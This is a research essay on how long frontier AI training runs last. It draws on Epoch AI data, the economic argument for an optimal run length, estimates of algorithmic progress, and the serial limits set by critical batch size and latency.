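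By Epoch's count, BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took 117 days to train, while GPT-3 took 15. *BLOOM* (2022) gives the model's training time as 3.5 months. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while GPT-3 has 175 billion and used 3.1 × 10²³. BLOOM's run was long because of the chips available to BigScience, the collaboration of hundreds of researchers that trained it, and not because of the model's size. BigScience used Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government, and the run's average speed was what about 300 of NVIDIA's A100 chips would provide at 40% utilisation.

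The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days by Epoch's count, twice as long as Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, but with a tenth of the compute. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the institute rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon's cloud because this was cheaper than dedicated supercomputing hardware. Meta used four times as many chips at its peak, and each was about three times as fast.

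Even so, 4,096 A100s at 40% utilisation would have finished Falcon-180B in about 86 days. A full cluster would have taken 180 days if its utilisation had averaged 19%. The rented machines had slower network connections than the best clusters, but the team found that bandwidth had only a limited effect on training speed. The institute also enlarged its cluster while gradually raising the batch size. That phase covered only the first 100 billion of 3,500 billion tokens, so it can hardly account for the extra three months unless the cluster stayed small for much longer. Interruptions or a shortage of chips could explain the rest, but the cause remains unknown.

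The longest run in Epoch's list, at 296 days, trained OpenAI Five, a system for the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The network's size does not explain the run's length, since it had 159 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

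OpenAI was still building OpenAI Five while it trained. The team kept changing the reward, the network's design and the parts of the game the system supported, and Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions. Starting again after each change would have taken too much time and money, so the team used a technique it called surgery, which transfers the old parameters into a network that fits the new setup and, as far as possible, plays as well as before. The team did this more than twenty times in ten months. One change came eight days before the match in which the system beat the world champions.

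Berner and colleagues then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and the final version of the game. Rerun used about a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. They say the training took two months, although the dates they give, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are less than four weeks apart. Either way, the final system could have learned the game in a small part of the 296 days that OpenAI Five took. OpenAI needed the rest to work out what the final system should be, so much of that time is better described as project length than as run duration.

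Smaller developers still train for long periods. LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, took 133 days to train. Grok 3 used about 130 times as much compute in two-thirds of the time. The longest run in a given year is therefore a poor guide to how long developers with the largest clusters train their models.

### How much of the growth in compute came from longer runs

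On the page that gives the 1.4 trend, Epoch AI also states that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. The two figures don't appear to match. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Because duration, chip numbers and chip speed multiply together, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

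share from duration = ln(growth in duration) / ln(growth in compute)

With 1.4 and 5, this gives 21%. The confidence interval for duration, 1.3 to 1.5, gives shares of 16% to 25%, still less than a third.

The one-third figure seems to come from a separate analysis, in which Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest models released since 2018. Training duration grew by a factor of 1.53 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Epoch divided the logarithm of each factor by the sum of the three logarithms, which gives 33% for duration, 41% for the number of chips and 27% for their speed.

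Those three factors multiply to 3.65, but measured compute in the same analysis grew by a factor of 4.17 a year. Epoch attributes the difference to missing data, since many models lack one or two of the three figures. Duration's share falls to 30% if total growth is 4.17, and to 26% if it is the fivefold growth of frontier language models. If duration also grew by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 1.53, its share falls to 21%. So the figure used for total growth accounts for a little more than half of the gap, and slower growth in duration accounts for the rest.

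| Comparison | Growth in duration | Growth in compute | Share from duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models since 2018, product of three factors | 1.53 a year | 3.65 a year | 33% |
| Largest models since 2018, measured compute | 1.53 a year | 4.17 a year | 30% |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 1.4 a year | 5 a year | 21% |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 6.3-fold in total | 68-fold in total | 44% |
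| GPT-4 to Grok 3 | slight fall | 17-fold in total | none |

The choice of models probably accounts for part of the difference in duration growth. The older analysis starts two years earlier and uses the ten largest models at any time, while the 1.4 trend uses the five largest and includes only language models. When Epoch repeated the older analysis with the top five, the share of growth from chip numbers rose from 40% to 48%, which left less for duration and chip speed, but the change was not statistically significant. The older estimate for duration is also uncertain, with a range of 1.37 to 1.71 between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a true rate of 1.4 would be consistent with both analyses.

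Epoch left utilisation out of its calculation. It had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and among those utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, enough to explain around 7% of the growth in compute. Including it would slightly lower the share of that growth explained by duration.

A fifth is therefore a better estimate than a third for frontier language models since 2020, but neither figure fits the most recent years well. In the comparison of individual models, longer training accounted for nearly half of the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and none of the growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also identifies larger clusters as the biggest cause of growth since 2018, and the model comparison suggests that their lead over the other causes has widened.

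### What counts as one run

These comparisons assume that everyone measures duration the same way. Epoch AI's durations include post-training but exclude the time spent training any previously published model that the developer started from.

This rule can give very different durations for the same work. Suppose two companies each spend 90 days on pre-training and then 60 days on reinforcement learning, but only the first publishes its pre-trained model before continuing. Epoch's rule gives 60 days for the first company's finished model and 150 days for the second's. As developers spend more time on reinforcement learning, these release decisions will have a larger effect on the recorded trend.

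Interruptions cause a similar problem. Berner and colleagues count 180 days of actual training for OpenAI Five and attribute the rest of the ten months to restarts and returns to earlier versions. Epoch's list uses the full 296 days. The longest run in the 2023 analysis, which used older Epoch data, is a six-month run from 2019, so it is almost certainly OpenAI Five counted at 180 days. The 180-day figure is better for estimating chip use, while the 296-day figure is better for estimating when the system could have been ready.

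Developers may also change the hardware during a run. Members of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, claimed in *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by switching hardware partway through. They were not describing their own work, so their claim is weak evidence about GPT-4, but such a switch could plausibly make a run longer than planned.

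Merging models makes the length of a run even harder to measure. A developer can make several copies of a partly trained model, train each on different data, and average their parameters into one final model. The calendar time is the shared training time plus that of the copy trained longest, while the chip-hours include the training of every copy. A record that gives only one of these figures could make the run look very short or very compute-intensive.

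The most useful convention for forecasting is to count training time from the original model, even if the developer published something along the way, and to list pauses separately. Few public records are detailed enough for this.

### What developers do not publish

Epoch AI's database lists training time for 558 of its 3,731 models (15%) and training compute for 38%. While preparing *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, its team emailed many AI researchers to ask how they chose the length of their runs. Many did not reply, and many who did could not disclose the information.

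Training durations are missing for many recent frontier models. Epoch AI's list of durations, which runs to July 2025, has no models from Anthropic, none from OpenAI after GPT-4, and no Google language models after Gemini 1.0 Ultra. It has only three entries from 2025: Grok 3, EXAONE 4.0 and FGN, an Earth-science model from Google DeepMind that trained for three days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, an unpublished draft on the same subject as the 1.4 trend, has estimates of both compute and duration for 19 of 42 frontier language models. The published analysis has durations for 38 models, and the difference remains unexplained.

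Some of the recorded durations are also estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the database fills in missing figures, the compute figure for GPT-4 depends on rough estimates of the model's training time and hardware, based on secondhand reports. An error in the training time would therefore make the compute figure wrong too. If GPT-4 trained on the same chips for 70 days instead of 95, it used about a quarter less compute.

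When a developer gives no figures for chip use, Epoch may base its estimate on typical runs. A duration inferred this way would tend to be close to the usual length even if the real run was unusually long or short, which could make the plateau look flatter than it is. It is unclear how many of the six largest runs this affects. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is more reliable than the one for GPT-4 because Meta published its chip-hours and cluster size.

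The missing data could bias the trend in either direction. Research groups with small clusters often publish their training durations and tend to train for a long time, which raises the average. If the companies with the largest clusters have started training for longer since 2023 but haven't disclosed it, the published data understate the growth.

xAI's models show how much a missing duration leaves open. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reports that Grok 3's pre-training used ten times the compute of Grok 2 on 100,000 H100s, but details of Grok 2's cluster are scarce, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from more chips and how much from more days. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on public statements from xAI that it calls "often vague". With 100,000 chips, that would take 103 days. With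 200,000, the size to which xAI planned to expand its cluster, it would take 51. Grok 4 could therefore have taken somewhat longer than Grok 3 or little more than half as long.

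## When a longer run stops paying

A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start training now or wait. Starting now leaves more days for training, but waiting gives the developer better chips, better methods and usually a bigger budget. Past some length, a run produces a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same day. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated that length in *The longest training run*, and their result is the main economic reason to expect that runs will not keep getting longer.

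### The best length for a fixed deadline

Sevilla and colleagues imagine a developer with a fixed sum of money who must finish training by date T and can choose the start date, S. The developer buys all the chips on the day training starts. The computing speed that a dollar buys grows exponentially:

H(t) = H₀ e^(g_H t)

The rate g_H is continuous, so a yearly growth factor of f corresponds to a rate of ln f. A run from S to T gets this much compute per dollar:

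F = H(S) × (T − S)

Differentiating with respect to the start date gives

dF/dS = H(S) × [g_H(T − S) − 1]

which is zero when T − S = 1/g_H. The best length is therefore 1/g_H, whatever the deadline. In 2022 Epoch AI estimated that the speed a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, so g_H was 0.281 and the best length was 3.55 years.

At that rate, a developer that waits a month gets chips that are about 2.3% better value. Waiting is worthwhile with five years left, because a month is only 1.7% of the remaining time. With one year left, a month is 8% of it, and the developer should have started long ago. The gain and the loss are equal when about 43 months remain.

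Developers can miss the best run length by a factor of two and still get most of the maximum compute. A run that lasts x times the best length gets x·e^(1−x) of the maximum, which is 82% for a run half as long as the best and 74% for one twice as long.

### Algorithms, budgets and chips added mid-run

Improving algorithms are another reason to wait. If they improve at a rate g_S and the developer fixes the training method on the first day, the best length becomes 1/(g_H + g_S). Sevilla and colleagues took g_S from the study of image classifiers that Cotra also used. Algorithms in that study improved 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year, which reduces the best length to 1.2 years.

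Budgets matter even more. The compute in large training runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a rate of about 1.31. Subtracting 0.281 for better chips leaves 1.03 for spending, so budgets were growing about 2.8-fold a year. With chips and budgets improving, the best length is nine months. With algorithms as well, it is 6.5 months. (An arithmetical error in the original version made this 2.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the result in 2023, but the article's introduction still gives a figure of under three months.)

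These cases assume that the developer buys chips only once. A developer can also save a partly trained model, add machines and resume training. If it immediately spends new money on chips for the current run, it doesn't need to delay the start to get a bigger budget. The best length then returns to 3.6 years when chips and budgets are both improving.

Sebastian DeLorenzo worked out what happens when algorithms improve too, and Sevilla and colleagues added the case in May 2026. New chips join during the run, but the training method stays as it was on the first day. With g_I for the growth of budgets, the best length L solves

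(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) g_H L + [g_S g_I/(g_I + g_H)²] (e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

This has no simple algebraic solution, but with the 2022 rates the numerical answer is 10.2 months. That is shorter than the 1.2 years for chips and algorithms alone because every chip added later also has to use the old method, which wastes more compute the more the cluster grows during the run.

| What improves | Chips added mid-run? | Best length |
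|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI recalculated the limit in 2025 with newer rates. Chips improved by a factor of 1.35 a year per dollar (1.25 to 1.47), and algorithms by a factor of 3 (2 to 6). The best length is then

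1/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 1/(0.30 + 1.10) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training durations keep growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, they will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch left budgets out of the update because developers can now add new chips during a run, given some engineering effort. DeLorenzo's case shows that budgets still matter when algorithms also improve. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Dividing that by 1.4 for longer runs leaves clusters growing about 3.6-fold, and dividing again by 1.35 for better chips leaves budgets growing about 2.6-fold. With this rough correction, DeLorenzo's equation gives 6.7 months instead of 8.6. Budgets may be growing faster, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic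 and threefold at OpenAI, though these totals include the cost of serving users.

The table repeats both calculations for other rates of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Best length, ignoring budgets (months) | Best length, budgets growing 2.6-fold and chips added mid-run (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| 2× | 12.1 | 8.9 |
| 3× | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 6× | 5.7 | 4.8 |
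| 10× | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 20× | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 60× | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 6-fold a year shortens the best run by about three months, and the duration trend then reaches the limit in about March 2026 instead of May 2027. But that date matters little if the three-month plateau of recent years continues. For three months to be the best length in the simple model, algorithms would have to improve about 40-fold a year. More likely, developers stop early for other reasons. Because the peak is broad, a three-month run still gets two-thirds of the maximum effective compute when the best length is 8.6 months.

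### Nine months now or three months later

Suppose two developers want a model nine months from now, and clusters grow 3.6-fold a year. One developer starts today and trains for nine months, while the other waits six months and trains for three. One unit of compute is what today's cluster does in a month.

The early run gets 9 units. After six months the available cluster is 1.9 times as large, so the late run gets 3 × 1.9, or 5.7 units. If only clusters improve, the early run comes out well ahead.

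If algorithms improve threefold a year, the late developer's methods are also 1.7 times as efficient. Its 5.7 units are then worth 9.8 of the early developer's, so the late run comes out ahead. The two runs would tie if algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year. A third developer could do better than both by starting in month four and training for five months, for a run worth 11.0 units.

The result changes again if both developers add chips as their budgets grow. The nine-month run is then worth 13.6 units and the three-month run 11.2, because the developer who starts early is no longer limited to today's cluster. Training for the last 6.7 months is best in this case, at 14.2 units, but that is only 5% more than training for all nine. The case against a nine-month run therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve and how easily a developer can enlarge a cluster during a run.

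### How fast algorithms improve

The limit depends more on algorithmic progress than on chips, and algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives 3- to 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the estimates and guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

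The threefold rate in the 2025 update comes from Epoch's study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took Hoffmann's formula for loss, assumed that each parameter and token became more effective every year, and found the rates of improvement that best fitted the results. Ho's review gives this estimate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks. It then estimates the effect of compute alone from three generations of Llama models, because Meta used the same methods for every size within a generation. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained,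 so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result is very sensitive to errors in the 0.168 figure. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of four, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives twenty.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reports efficiency gains of about 3.5-fold a year, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. This figure includes gains from post-training, but the estimated effect of compute comes from only two model families. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models and finds that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between a period centred on spring 2023 and one centred on late 2024, or about 3.4-fold a year.

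The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each of several levels of capability. The median level gives a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Both figures rest on few models. Ho points out that this method can produce absurd results: GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement a year.

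At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses records from a public competition to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Together with the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, the records imply a 1.6-fold improvement a year with the data held constant, or about 2.2-fold with better use of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) puts gains in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer, at only about 30% a year. The post's author admits to having no experience training language models.

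These researchers are partly measuring different things. MIRI's figure describes how quickly small models catch up with older large ones, often through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. The compute figures usually leave out the larger model's compute, so the saving looks bigger than it is. Distillation also helps much less when a developer is trying to build the most capable model yet. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell 50-fold over the period they studied. But they attribute 80 to 90% of differences in performance at the frontier to compute.

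The gains from algorithmic progress also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains to the switch from LSTMs (an older type of language model) to the Transformer and the adoption of Hoffmann's balance of parameters and data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. Over about a decade, algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20 for runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but by a factor of more than 3,000 for frontier runs. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the frontier figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

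This undermines the usual way of measuring progress, which credits algorithms with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the method misspecified for this reason. If a new design helps more at larger scales, its benefits grow as developers add compute, and the method counts that growth as new progress every year even if nobody has invented anything.

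Differences between companies cause further errors. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* shows that the usual estimates are too low if the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. Ho accepts that this could have made the growth rate in Epoch's original estimate as much as nine times too high. The older 44-fold figure for image classifiers has a similar weakness, because it depends on the choice of target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that progress looks faster when the target is harder.

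To decide how long to train, a developer needs to know how much better a frontier run would be if it started a month later, which is a narrower quantity than any of these estimates. Gains from distillation into small models barely count, and gains from applying existing methods at a larger scale don't count because the calculation already includes the extra compute. A developer can also adopt better post-training methods, and some better data, after the run has begun. This suggests a rate near the bottom of the published range. If the rate is between 1.6 and 3, the best length is between 7 and 16 months. The main argument for a higher rate is that companies may know of improvements they have not published. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, which would give seven months in the simple model.

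### Whether developers follow the model

In the 2023 analysis of 95 training runs, an Epoch AI mentee found that developers don't seem to choose their schedules this way. The average run used a type of chip that was 2.5 years old and offered about half the speed per dollar of the best one available. Among runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average chip type was three years old.

The model also assumes that a longer run means using older, worse chips. If so, the longer runs in any given year should have used chips with less speed per dollar. The data showed no such relationship except in 2016, when there were only four runs. New chip generations arrive every one or two years, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually gets the same chips.

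Members of EleutherAI told the mentee that they and other researchers don't generally plan around future hardware, because it improves in large jumps that are hard to predict. The mentee concluded with over 95% confidence that the model doesn't describe how developers have chosen the length of their runs, and with 85% confidence that this will remain true.

The old chips are good evidence that the model doesn't describe behaviour well, but they affect the limit less. Chips account for only about a fifth of the combined growth rate in the 2025 update. Leaving them out and keeping threefold algorithmic progress raises the best length from 8.6 to 10.9 months.

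Longer runs in the test also got much more compute per dollar. This is weaker evidence than it looks that developers could have done better by training for longer. The calculation counted the full price of the chips against each run, however short, so longer runs were almost bound to look cheaper per unit of compute. The model also predicts that compute per dollar will rise with length until a run reaches its best length, and nearly all the runs were much shorter than that.

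The longest run in the data, almost certainly OpenAI Five, lasted six months, which exceeds the 5.4-month limit calculated with an updated rate of algorithmic progress for the case where chips, algorithms and budgets all improve. If OpenAI Five is counted at its full 296 days, it would also exceed the nine-month limit for the case where only chips and budgets improve. But OpenAI later trained Rerun with the finished design, and it surpassed OpenAI Five with only a fifth of the compute, which is a good example of a run that starts later beating one that started earlier.

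Sevilla replied that the argument still gives a convincing upper bound on the length of training runs, once it allows for uncertainty about the trends. As he understands it, developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing later. He expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

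The distinction in the reply is fair, since a limit can hold even if nobody calculates it. A developer that also wants to release early will choose a run shorter than the model's optimal length, which keeps it under the limit. But this also makes the limit hard to test, because three-month runs are equally consistent with a limit of nine months or three years.

### Deadlines, rented chips and reuse

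The same result holds without a fixed deadline, which matters because developers can often postpone a release. After L years, a run on a fixed cluster is adding to its total compute at a proportional rate of 1/L a year, while the best run that a rival could finish on the same day improves at rate g. Once L passes 1/g, the old run falls further behind each day. Under the 2025 figures, g is 1.4 a year, while a run's compute grows at a rate of 2.0 a year after six months and only 1.0 after a year.

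This argument assumes that the competing companies have similar clusters. Sevilla and colleagues reason that many companies start runs at different times, so the largest model in any quarter will come from whichever company trained for closest to the best length. If the best length is 8.6 months, a developer with twice its rivals' computing power could train for anywhere between 2 and 23 months and still match a rival that trained for the best length. A clear leader can therefore ignore the limit for some time.

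A developer who rents chips by the hour doesn't need a long run to get full value from them. As long as prices keep falling, it should wait until just before the deadline, rent a huge number of chips and train very briefly. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model fails for a rented run that needs only a small fraction of the available capacity. But the largest runs need more chips than a developer can rent at short notice, and limits on parallel training prevent very short runs even when chips are available. Rented runs can also be long, as Falcon-180B's was at 180 days.

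Buying chips is also more like renting them than the model assumes. The model charges the whole price of a cluster to one run, as if the chips were worthless afterwards, but developers then use them to train their next model or serve customers. A short run on a large cluster is therefore cheaper than it appears, so the best run length is probably shorter than the calculated one. If researchers also use the cluster in the months before the run for experiments that improve the final method, starting late is even less of a disadvantage.

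Sevilla and colleagues argue that uncertainty also favours shorter runs, because a developer who has committed a cluster for a year can't easily respond to a better chip or a new method. Changing the method mid-run, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five, avoids part of this problem, but Rerun shows how much compute such a run can waste. The difficulty of changing course and the value of reusing chips together make a limit of under a year more plausible than the 16 months that slow algorithmic progress would allow. This limit applies to developers in close competition, and a company with a large lead or no suitable replacement for its current run could reasonably train for longer.

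## Why more chips cannot always shorten a run

The economic argument sets a ceiling on the length of a training run. Training also has a minimum length, because updates are serial steps: each one starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. However many chips a developer has,

training duration ≥ number of updates × shortest possible time per update

Pre-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 1.15 million updates. If that took 78 days, each update lasted about six seconds. Developers can use extra chips to shorten a run by finishing each update faster, or by putting more text into each update so that the run needs fewer updates. Both methods have limits, and the technical case for longer runs is that developers will reach those limits before they reach the amount of compute they want.

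### How many updates a run needs

Each update follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters reduces the loss fastest. The true gradient is an average over all the text the model could see. Training software estimates it from one batch, so the estimate is noisy. While the noise is large, doubling the batch makes each update nearly twice as useful, so the run needs about half as many updates. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger batch barely reduces the number of updates needed.

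McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measured this with the gradient noise scale:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient from one training example to the next. An update from a batch of size B achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the improvement that a perfect gradient would give, so a batch equal to the noise scale achieves half. Averaged over a whole run, this gives

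(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates and E the number of training examples needed to reach a given loss. S_min is the fewest updates that could reach that loss, using very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples, using very small ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Since E is the batch size B times S, the equation gives E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit) and S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B).

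| Batch size (multiple of critical) | Examples needed (multiple of minimum) | Updates needed (multiple of minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

At the critical batch size, a run uses twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of updates. From there, adding chips can at most halve the number of updates. A batch ten times larger achieves most of that reduction but uses 5.5 times as much data and compute.

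McCandlish and colleagues tested the noise scale on eight tasks, including image recognition and the game Dota 2, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch size to within about an order of magnitude. The noise scale also rises during training as the loss falls, so developers can start with small batches and enlarge them. According to *LIBRA* (2026), DeepSeek-V3's batches grew fivefold over 469 billion tokens, and MiniMax-01's grew from 16 million to 128 million tokens. *Seesaw* (2025) points out that such schedules lack a theoretical justification, so better ones may exist.

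### How the critical batch size grows

The noise scale is a poor guide for language models. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use an update rule called Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size of two OLMo language models by several orders of magnitude. To measure the critical size directly, they trained copies of saved checkpoints on another 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes and found the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss.

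For *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more updates than perfect scaling would predict, a stricter standard than the doubling in the original definition. When model size and the amount of text grew together, the critical batch size rose as the 0.47 power of either. With the amount of text fixed, it rose only as the 0.087 power of model size, so nearly all the growth came from the text.

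Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras got a similar result in *Power Lines* (2025), using hundreds of models and the original definition of critical batch size. The critical batch size grew as about the 0.46 power of the number of tokens, or the 0.49 to 0.53 power when they included their larger runs in the fit. The agreement is good evidence that critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of tokens, at least for models of up to a few billion parameters.

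In the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size rose quickly early in training and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates by starting with a small batch size and doubling it twice. They couldn't tell whether the rise and levelling off within a run is consistent with square-root growth between runs.

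Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, challenge the equation itself. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues found that during the constant phase, large batches need more text than small ones to reach a high loss but less text to reach a low one, which the original equation does not allow. In their replacement equation, the most data-efficient batch grows as the loss falls, but a run still needs a minimum number of updates. The serial limit therefore remains, although its size may differ.

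Better update rules might raise the critical batch size. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, needs fewer training tokens than Adam and keeps this advantage as batches grow past the critical size. However, *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that the advantage narrowed at the largest batches in tests on a 320-million-parameter model.

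### What happens with 100 times the compute

By Hoffmann's law, the best amount of text, D, grows roughly as the square root of compute, C. If the critical batch size grows as the square root of D, then

updates = D/B ∝ D^0.5 ∝ C^0.25

With 100 times the compute, the run needs 100^0.25, or about 3.2, times as many updates. The table uses the measured exponents instead and adds the case where the critical size stops growing.

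| Growth of critical batch size | Growth of updates | Updates for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| D^0.5 (square-root rule) | C^0.25 | 3.2 times |
| D^0.47 (Zhang and colleagues) | C^0.27 | 3.4 times |
| D^0.46 (Bergsma and colleagues, smaller runs) | C^0.27 | 3.5 times |
| D^0.49 to D^0.53 (Bergsma and colleagues, all runs) | C^0.24 to C^0.26 | 3.0 to 3.2 times |
| None (a lasting plateau) | C^0.5 | 10 times |

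Training text grows slightly faster than the square root of compute in Hoffmann's fit, and slightly slower in the 2024 refit. Across the two fits, the measured exponents imply between 2.9 and 3.9 times as many updates.

A run with 100 times the compute and 3.2 times as many updates can take the same time as before if the cluster is 100 times as fast. Each update contains 32 times as much work, but the faster cluster finishes it in about a third of the time an update took before. For a run like Llama's, the time per update would fall from six seconds to about two, and the whole run would still take 78 days. Training has to get longer only when the chips cannot finish each update that quickly.

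### How fast an update can be

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. After the last layer, the calculation runs back through the stack to compute the gradient. Developers can divide this work by giving chips different parts of the batch, different parts of each layer, or different layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also put different experts, or subnetworks that each handle only some tokens, on different chips. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated combinations of all four methods to find the largest run that could finish in three months.

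The first problem is moving data. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, so smaller matrices need more data movement for the same amount of arithmetic. An H100 can do about 299 multiplications in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. With one-byte numbers, n must be at least about 900, or the chip will spend time waiting for data. Dividing the work among more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller, and the chips must also exchange partial results over a slower network.

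Giving chips different layers causes another delay, because chips with later layers must wait for chips with earlier layers to finish. With p groups of chips and a batch cut into m pieces, the idle fraction under a simple schedule is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). Eight groups are idle 47% of the time with eight pieces and 10% with 64. Newer schedules can remove the idle time, but they also need many pieces, which again makes the matrices smaller.

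The other limit is latency, the shortest time an operation takes however little work it contains. A matrix multiplication on an A100, the generation before the H100, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and sending data between chips takes a few more. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a total of 9 microseconds. They treat the model as a stack of blocks, with two multiplications per block on the way up and two on the way down, so for 100 blocks:

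shortest time per update = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

At that speed, all of Llama's updates would take about 70 minutes. Latency is therefore far from limiting present runs.

For a dense model trained on H100s in three months, data movement starts to reduce utilisation substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Adding chips beyond this point still makes training faster, but less efficient. For example, if utilisation is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, eight times as many chips give four times the speed. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, latency alone would take up the full three months, and adding chips would not shorten the run.

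Unless the hardware or the method changes, only a longer run can go past the latency limit. With the same batch size and depth, the most compute a run can use grows with the square of its duration, because more time allows both a larger model and more text. Ten times the compute then takes 3.2 times as long, and 100 times the compute takes ten times as long.

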